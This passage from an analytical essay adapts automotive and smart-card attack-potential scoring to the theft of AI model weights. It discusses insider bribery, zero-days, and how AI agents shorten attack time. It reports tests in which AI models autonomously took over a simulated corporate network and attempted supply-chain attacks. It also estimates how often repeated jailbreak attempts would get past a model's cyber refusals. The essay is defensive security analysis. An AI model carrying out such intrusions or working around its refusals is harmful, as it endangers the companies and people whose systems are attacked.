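The difference may come from time, the only factor on which the found zero-day exceeds OC2's budget. If an expert could find a suitable flaw in three weeks, time would fall from 17 to 4 points and the attack would be within budget. RAND's 2 might mean that some flaws take only weeks to find, or that few attackers at this level would succeed however long they tried, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which. With the factor levels, an analyst can see which estimate to check, and which to change if, for example, an AI tool shortens the search.

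The budget test puts exposed credentials within reach of every class, but RAND gives OC1 only a 40–60% chance of success. This is partly because not every company has left a usable credential exposed, whereas attack potential assumes that the weakness exists.

The automotive labels alone would be misleading. Exposed credentials and the bought zero-day both have high feasibility, but an amateur with $1,000 can use only the credentials, because they can't afford a zero-day priced around $500,000. The standard's advice to use the most feasible path makes this worse. A zero-day can be bought or found, so the whole vector would get the buyer's 12 points and a high rating, even for attackers with no money. The budget test avoids this by checking both paths against each class.

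### Judgements that remain open

Each level in the three cases depends on an assumption that another analyst could reject. The next table shows that some of these disagreements would change the rating.

| Changed assumption | Case | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layman can use the credential | Exposed credentials | 4: high | 1: high |
| An expert finds the flaw in three weeks | Zero-day found | 24: low | 11: high |
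| The flawed system is difficult to reach | Zero-day found | 24: low | 33: very low |
| The flawed system is difficult to reach | Zero-day bought | 12: high | 21: low |
| The score covers the seller's work instead of the price | Zero-day bought | 12: high | 24: low |

The last row could be scored on either the discovery of the weakness or its purchase. Common Criteria scores include the effort of discovery, which took somebody months in this case. But they also have to reflect the easiest combination of factors, which for an attacker with enough money is a purchase. Scoring the purchase makes more sense when the aim is to learn who could attack now.

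A state may be able to reuse a capability from an earlier operation instead of buying or searching for one. In the smart card method's terms, it has already completed identification and has only exploitation left. A company that scored only the search would overestimate the effort needed by the attackers it has most reason to fear.

The 4 points for the exposed credential apply only if the credential works by itself. RAND's scores assume a company with roughly the protections of SL1, and RAND's benchmark for that level includes multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so a password alone may be useless. If the attacker also has to get past the second check, that step needs a separate score.

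The choice of points table can matter as much as the choice of levels. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the table used by EVITA, a project on in-vehicle network security. That table gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, where ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17, so the found zero-day totals 17 and needs only Moderate attack potential. In the general Common Criteria table, the total is 14 if the work takes two months, 17 if it takes three and 24 if it takes six. The ISO/SAE 21434 table gives 24 in all three cases.

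EVITA also has rules for combining attacks. If an attacker needs every one of several steps, the combination gets the feasibility of the hardest step, and if any one of them is enough, it gets the feasibility of the easiest. Suppose a theft requires an exposed credential and then a zero-day that the attacker has to find. On the automotive scale, the credential step rates high and the zero-day step rates low, so the combined rating is low. If the attacker can buy the zero-day instead, both steps rate high and so does the combination. The rule is simple to apply, but it doesn't account for the time added by extra steps or the chance that one of them fails, which matters for thefts that chain several vectors.

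### Where the scale runs out

An attack that takes ten professionals from several fields up to six months scores 17 points for time and 8 for multiple experts. With public information, unlimited access and standard equipment, the other three factors add nothing, so the total is 25. Its feasibility is therefore rated very low, the lowest label on the scale. An attack that takes a thousand people several years scores 19 + 8 = 27 on the same assumptions and gets the same label.

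Splitting the top band into smaller ones would not solve the problem, because the totals within it are in the wrong order. If the ten professionals also need one piece of bespoke equipment, their attack scores 32 and ranks as harder than the thousand-person operation.

The top band, very low feasibility, also contains 694 of the 1,280 possible combinations of levels in the automotive table, including 95% of the combinations in which the attack takes more than a month. A car maker may have little reason to distinguish among attacks that hardly anyone would mount against a car, but an AI developer has to distinguish among attacks in this band when choosing between SL3, SL4 and SL5.

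EVITA's points separate the classes slightly better, distinguishing OC3 from the classes above it but not OC4 from OC5. The ten professionals score 10 + 8 = 18, which is in the Moderate band, while the thousand-person operation still scores 27.

The smart card bands work less well for weight theft. Weight theft resembles the case of cards that share a key, so under ENISA's general rule the exploitation column would add no points. The factors for the number of samples and for special samples from the developer do not apply to weights either, which leaves only four factors in the identification column.

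| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Zero-day found in five months | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Zero-day bought | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Ten professionals for five months | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| A thousand people for several years | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Hardest level on all four factors | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 29 |

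The first five attacks all fall in the lowest band, which ends at 15 points. On a literal reading, a company that only a thousand-person operation could rob is rated as having no resistance. Even the hardest possible combination scores 29, two points short of the top band. ENISA's special rule for bespoke equipment would raise the bought zero-day to Moderate, above the thousand-person operation.

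Adding exploitation points would not distinguish between the two large operations. If each new theft took as much work as the first, both would gain 18 points for a total of 32 and move from the lowest band to the highest. Unlike these operations, the attacks that suit ENISA's bands are ones a laboratory can try on a chip within about three months.

### Longer scales for time, staff and money

The budget test would work better if its scales extended as far as RAND's classes. Time needs levels beyond six months. The number of people needs its own scale, because expertise describes only the kinds of specialist an attack requires. Money also needs its own scale, because only the equipment factor reflects it, and that factor's highest level covers everything from a few expensive tools to a billion-dollar programme.

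| Elapsed time | Staff | Money | Lowest class that can meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one week | One person | Up to $1,000 | OC1 |
| Up to one month | One person | Up to $10,000 | OC2 |
| Up to six months | Up to 10 people | Up to $1 million | OC3 |
| Up to one year | Up to 100 people | Up to $10 million | OC4 |
| Several years | Up to 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion | OC5 |
| Longer | More than 1,000 people | More than $1 billion | None |

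An analyst reads each column separately, and the most demanding of the three determines the class. An attack that takes 40 specialists eight months and costs $4 million is within the capability of OC4 but not OC3. If it takes 400 specialists, only OC5 can carry it out. The automotive table gives each version 27 points for time and expertise. The last row also lets the analyst record that an attack is beyond every class, which is not possible with the present table.

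These levels have no points, and it would be a mistake to add up points for time, staff and money, because that would count much of the same cost three times. RAND's budget for an OC4 operation is at most $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 per person, so wages alone could use all of it.

Checking each limit separately creates a different problem, because more of one factor can't make up for less of another. An attack planned for 20 people over two months exceeds OC3's limit of ten people, but ten people might do the same work in four months, within OC3's six-month limit. The analyst therefore has to consider how each class would organise the attack and may need to record several versions of it. This takes more work than assigning a single score, and two analysts may think of different versions.

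The longer scales also do not measure the quality of the staff. RAND's OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, which exceeds the automotive table's definition of "expert". A higher expertise level could cover this, but outsiders would have trouble applying it because they do not know which techniques states keep secret.

### Existing proposals for AI systems

Nobody appears to have published attack potential scores for the theft of model weights. The closest proposal is *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by a working group of the French organisations Campus Cyber and Hub France IA. It rates an attack's technical ease on five criteria: time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access. Each criterion gets a value from 1 (hardest) to 3 (easiest), and the overall rating is the rounded average.

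In the group's example, an attacker corrupts the data that a public chatbot keeps learning from. The attack is quick and needs no special resources, skill, knowledge or access, so it scores 3 on every criterion. An attack that takes weeks or months would score 1 for time, and one that needs administrator rights would score 1 for access. The resources criterion gives 1 to attacks suited to state groups, 2 to those suited to organised groups and 3 to those an amateur could manage.

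The method covers attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting training data or extracting a model through its answers. It excludes generic attacks on computer systems, which make up most of RAND's vectors. Applying it to those vectors anyway shows how much information can be lost when scores are averaged.

| Attack | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Average and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
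| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8: high ease |
| Zero-day found | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2: medium ease |
| Zero-day bought | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4: medium ease |
| A thousand people for several years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8: medium ease |

The thousand-person operation gets the same rating as one expert searching for a flaw, because easy access and public knowledge offset its hardest levels on the other three factors. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe their scales as subjective and ask readers to adapt them to their own organisations. They consider the time scale especially fragile, since an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may take less now.

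*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also applies the automotive method to a system that contains AI, rating attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars. It leaves out elapsed time because most of these attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which would make the factor meaningless. It bases the window of opportunity on the distance at which the original researchers carried out the attack. Distance is easier to check than an analyst's impression of access, but it would mean little for a theft over a network. Leaving out time would be even worse for rating weight theft, because the found zero-day would drop from 24 points to 7, below the bought one at 11.

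In *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning models, Schröder and Breier ran two attacks on one neural network. They measured the attacker's effort by time in seconds, computing resources and number of steps, separately from the damage. They describe a way to combine the three measures of effort, although Breier and Hou summarise the work as concluding that a single value cannot express the effort. Such measurements are easier to reproduce than an expert's estimate, and they might suit model extraction, where a program carries out most of the attack. They cannot show how long a team would need to find an unknown flaw in a company's software.

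## What the five factors leave out

Evaluators developed attack potential scoring for products that a laboratory can buy, open and attack. Model weight theft may instead depend on a disloyal employee, tools the thief already owns, or careless practices at one company. The five factors cover these poorly or not at all, though some of the gaps have workable remedies.

### Bribing an employee

If a foreign intelligence service wants an engineer at an AI company to copy the weights, the number of points depends on whose effort the analyst counts. The levels below are illustrative and use the automotive table.

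| What the analyst scores | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window of opportunity | Equipment | Total and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an engineer who is already looking for a buyer | Up to one week: 1 | Layman: 0 | Public: 0 | Easy: 1 | Standard: 0 | 2: high |
| Winning over an engineer who is not | Up to six months: 17 | Layman: 0 | Public: 0 | Easy: 1 | Standard: 0 | 18: medium |
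| The knowledge and access the engineer contributes | Up to one week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Difficult: 10 | Standard: 0 | 25: very low |

None of these totals reflects how likely the engineer is to agree. Another six months of effort may well turn up a software flaw but will not necessarily corrupt an honest engineer.

RAND argues that recruiting employees is easier and less risky than many people assume, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. They can pose as supporters of a cause the employee believes in, or offer payment for trying a new product. They can also talk an employee into breaking a minor rule and then threaten to report it. Employees' motives also vary. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, acted on her political views, while the FBI agent Robert Hanssen claimed he spied only for money.

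The five factors also leave out counter-intelligence, a company's efforts to detect and stop recruiters. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe. A recruiter who can approach all of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one accomplice. If only 20 employees have access, the chance is 18%. If all 200 have access but each also has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, and the first report ends the operation, the chance falls from 87% to 9%. The attack potential is the same in all three cases. Real companies would benefit less from reporting, because a recruiter using a false identity can try again under another one.

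The best remedy is to treat recruitment as a starting condition. The analyst assumes a cooperating employee in a specified role and scores only the rest of the theft. If two people have to approve every copy of the weights, the analyst assumes two cooperating employees. If each of 20 employees has the same 1% chance of accepting, the probability that at least two would accept is less than 2%. This calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which colleagues with a shared grievance would not do.

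RAND's benchmark for SL3 already includes approval by several people and software interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. An auditor can check the number of accomplices a theft needs against the company's access rules. This remedy works for the technical part of the attack but leaves experts to judge the chance of recruitment. That is a large omission, since participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop on algorithmic insights consistently ranked human intelligence operations as the most important threat.

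### Criminal gangs and insiders in one class

RAND's third class, OC3, contains both criminal gangs and insiders, who are capable of different attacks. The gang can buy a zero-day that the insider cannot afford, while the insider can exploit a confidential weakness in an internal tool that the gang does not know about. Their total scores do not show this difference. In the illustrative budgets for each class, the gang's limits add up to 39 points and the insider's to 41.

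The separate profiles in those budgets avoid most of this confusion, but they don't cover a gang that recruits an insider. This case is realistic because RAND gives bribery a score of 4 for OC3. Together, the gang and the insider have the higher of their two limits on every factor, for a total of 53 out of 57 points. They could carry out attacks that neither could alone, such as one that needs both bespoke equipment and strictly confidential knowledge.

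The analyst therefore needs a third profile for this partnership. Using it for the whole class would exaggerate what most gangs can do, but leaving it out would make SL3 look easier to achieve than it is. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities.

### Tools and access already paid for

RAND argues that people often overstate the cost of an attack for states when they judge its difficulty by what it would cost to develop and carry out from scratch. States maintain tools and infrastructure and use them in many operations, so the relevant cost of the next theft is its marginal cost, the additional cost of one more operation.

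For example, a state might spend $2 million developing a way into a widely used program and $20,000 adapting it to each target. The first operation costs $2.02 million and every later one $20,000. If each use also has a 5% chance of revealing the flaw to defenders, and a replacement would cost another $2 million, the expected loss per use is $100,000 and the marginal cost rises to $120,000. This is six times the direct expense but only about 6% of the cost of the first operation.

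Such tools can stay useful for a long time. A 2017 RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by an outsider.

Scoring identification and exploitation separately captures part of this difference. In the smart card table, finding a zero-day in five months scores 12 points for identification. If the finished program can then be used against another company in up to a week (4 points) by a proficient person (2) with an ordinary computer (2), exploitation scores 8. A state that already has the program only needs to do the exploitation step. The total of 20 doesn't show this, so the analyst has to report the two scores separately.

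The separate columns don't help with access that an attacker already has. Another attacker can't reuse an agent who joined the company three years ago, or a device hidden at one of its suppliers, the way they could rerun a script. RAND notes that states can train people for sensitive jobs long before choosing a target company, so the cost of that training may not be attributable to any single theft.

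A more general remedy is to state what the attacker has at the start and score only the remaining work. On the automotive scale, the self-found zero-day scores 24 points if the attacker starts from scratch. It scores 12 if the attacker already has a working program, or 5 if the analyst also gives no points for equipment the attacker owns. This remedy works for capabilities that analysts know about or are willing to assume, but it cannot reveal which capabilities a state has.

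The size of the stockpile also matters. RAND points out that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because the larger stock can overcome defences that would stop an attacker using a single flaw. Its benchmarks therefore require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An analyst could record how many independent layers a theft has to break through, which would measure resistance to such an attacker better than the points for finding one flaw.

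### A changing company instead of a fixed product

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product, but an AI company hires people, installs software and moves data every day. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public online access, and installation at another organisation. A forgotten backup in any of them can expose the weights even if the other settings are well secured.

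Even strict network separation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, had about 300 unintended communication events a year. A score for stealing weights from an isolated network might therefore be accurate on most days but far too high when the network is accidentally connected to another one.

Analysts could instead rate a reference configuration, a written description of an imaginary company. It would specify where the weights are, who can reach them, which logins need a hardware key and how quickly staff respond to alarms. RAND's assumption of an average technology company with SL1 protection is a rough version of this. With a fuller description, raters would all score the same case and could safely publish their reasons.

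Each company would then have to check how it differs from the reference. For example, if the reference requires a hardware key for every administrator and an old account at the company still accepts a leaked password, the easiest attack might score 4 points instead of 24. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons of systems against a baseline configuration, which could automatically catch some of these differences, but not employees holding the door open for strangers.

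A simulated network called Zero Energy illustrates how hard it is to keep to a written design. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it to test how well AI models can attack a company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This happened even though the network was small and had no real users, specialists had built it, and government experts had helped review its security design.

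A reference configuration would still make ratings easier to compare and repeat. Whether the ratings are valid for a given company depends on how closely and how often the company checks itself against that configuration.

### Detection, attribution and secrecy

The window of opportunity factor covers detection only to the extent that detection limits an attacker's access. This works well for copying weights because the files are large. Copying two terabytes takes less than six hours at 100 megabytes per second, 23 days at one megabyte per second, and almost eight months at 0.1 megabytes per second. Under the Common Criteria definitions, these three cases require easy, moderate and difficult access, which score 1, 4 and 10 points. Slower copying also increases elapsed time, so the analyst may count the same obstacle twice.

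RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. The experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits are effective and whether normal work could continue under them. The points would show how much a limit helps if it works, but not whether an attacker could get around it.

Detecting the theft after the copying is finished does not affect the score. Since a company cannot revoke stolen weights, an alarm helps only if someone acts on it before the thief has enough of the model to use.

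The factors also leave out what happens to an attacker who is identified. An army that seizes a data centre, for example, would score 15 points: up to a month of planning (4), trained soldiers (3), an address found in public sources (0), less than a day of access to the building (1) and weapons that count as bespoke equipment (7). That is medium feasibility, so the attack ranks as easier than finding a zero-day, which scores 24. RAND gives military takeover a score of only 2 even for OC5, and notes that it would have enormous costs and probably provoke serious retaliation.

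Attackers can sometimes avoid blame. RAND observes that a capable group can anonymously hire local criminals for a simple burglary at almost no risk to itself. An armed break-in is easier to trace because it requires people with special training and equipment.

Analysts could account for secrecy by defining success more precisely, scoring one attack that only has to obtain the weights and another that must also remain undetected for, say, six months. The second would need more time, more skill or better access, which the existing factors can express. Attribution is harder to include because its consequences depend on the attacker's politics and how the victim's government responds, so it belongs in a separate estimate of whether somebody would attempt the theft.

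### How AI tools change a score

AI agents can read code, test it for flaws and write exploits, which reduces the time an attack takes and the skill its human operator needs. If an agent shortens the search for a zero-day from six months to one, the total falls from 24 points to 11, and feasibility rises from low to high. If a proficient person can also supervise the search instead of an expert, the total falls to 8.

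The automotive table would give little warning that attacks were getting faster. Its points jump after one month and then stay level up to six months, so an attack that once took six months and now takes five weeks has the same score. The general Common Criteria table would show a gradual decline in points. Recording the estimated number of weeks beside the points would show the trend in either table.

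Recent tests suggest that such reductions are realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The two models started with a connection to the network but no login for its main systems. They worked without human help, and nobody had planted an attack route. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are within RAND's limits for an OC1 attacker, an amateur with several days and $1,000.

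However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and stop an attack, and one of Windows' built-in defences was off for technical reasons. The test is therefore better evidence about elapsed time and expertise than about the window of opportunity at a company that monitors its network.

The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% for the previous model to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

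The developer partly controls who can use these abilities. OpenAI's *path to astra* states that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do worse, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

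These limits do not apply to models that anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

Analysts must also decide which factor covers an AI model used in an attack. A model on general sale would count as standard equipment and add no points, while one available only to selected customers might count as specialised or bespoke. Releasing that model to the public would then lower the score immediately, as publishing an attack can. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a flaw, but suggests no points for it.

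An analyst may also count the same AI tool twice. Suppose an attack needs multiple experts and the amateur attacker is rated proficient. The analyst could lower the attack's requirement to one expert because an AI agent does part of the work, or raise the amateur's level to expert because the amateur has the agent. Either change alone leaves the attack out of reach, but both together put it within reach. The analyst should therefore count the tool in either the attack's requirement or the attacker's level, not both.

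When attacks take less effort, attackers can also carry out more of them, and none of the five factors measures this increase. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and to increase the scale of their operations, but not to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). An exposed password already scores only 4 points, so AI can hardly lower its score, but AI can help one person search for such passwords at thousands of companies.

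So far the effect on real attacks is less clear than the test results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Faster repairs give attackers less time to use a flaw, which partly offsets the faster search. Attackers may also be slow to adopt new tools, or defenders may not have noticed the attacks. A score can therefore fall before the number of known attacks rises.

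### When a score expires

In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. By that standard, RAND's 2024 scores need updating, and RAND itself says the scores estimate only current feasibility.

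Every score should therefore have a date, an expiry date and a list of events that would require an earlier review. For digital attacks by OC1 to OC3, four months would be a reasonable lifetime. It is the shorter end of the gap that AISI measured, so by then these attackers may be able to download a model as capable as the best closed one on the day of the rating. Scores for burglary or bribery could last longer, perhaps a year. Some events should trigger a review at once:

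| Event | What to score again |
|---|---|
| A new AI model solves attack tests that earlier ones failed | Time and expertise for digital attacks |
| A similarly capable model becomes available to download | Equipment, and the budgets of the weaker attacker classes |
| Somebody publishes an attack or sells a tool for it | Time, expertise and equipment for that attack |
| The company changes who can reach the weights, or how | Knowledge and window of opportunity |
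| Investigators find that a state has held a capability for years | The assumed starting position |

Keeping the factors separate reduces the work in these reviews, because the analyst does not have to rescore all of them. For example, a new AI model does not change the number of guards outside a building, so a score based on the guards can stay the same.

The review could start with a fixed set of test attacks. Whenever a developer releases a stronger model, a laboratory would run it on the same tests and compare the time and cost with earlier results. Analysts could also refuse to count tests that predate the current generation of AI models, extending the rule that a chip gets no credit for resistance without evidence. This would keep old results from making a system look safer than it is, but a company would have to pay for frequent testing. It would also do little to help assess attacks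 that no laboratory can stage.

A company cannot tell from an expiry date how difficult an attack will be later. RAND warns that some of the strongest protections may take years to build, so a company that waits for a low score before starting could be exposed until it finishes. For planning, the analyst can publish a second score that assumes a stated amount of AI progress, such as enough to find the zero-day in one month. The company could then decide whether its defences must withstand this easier attack by the time they are ready.
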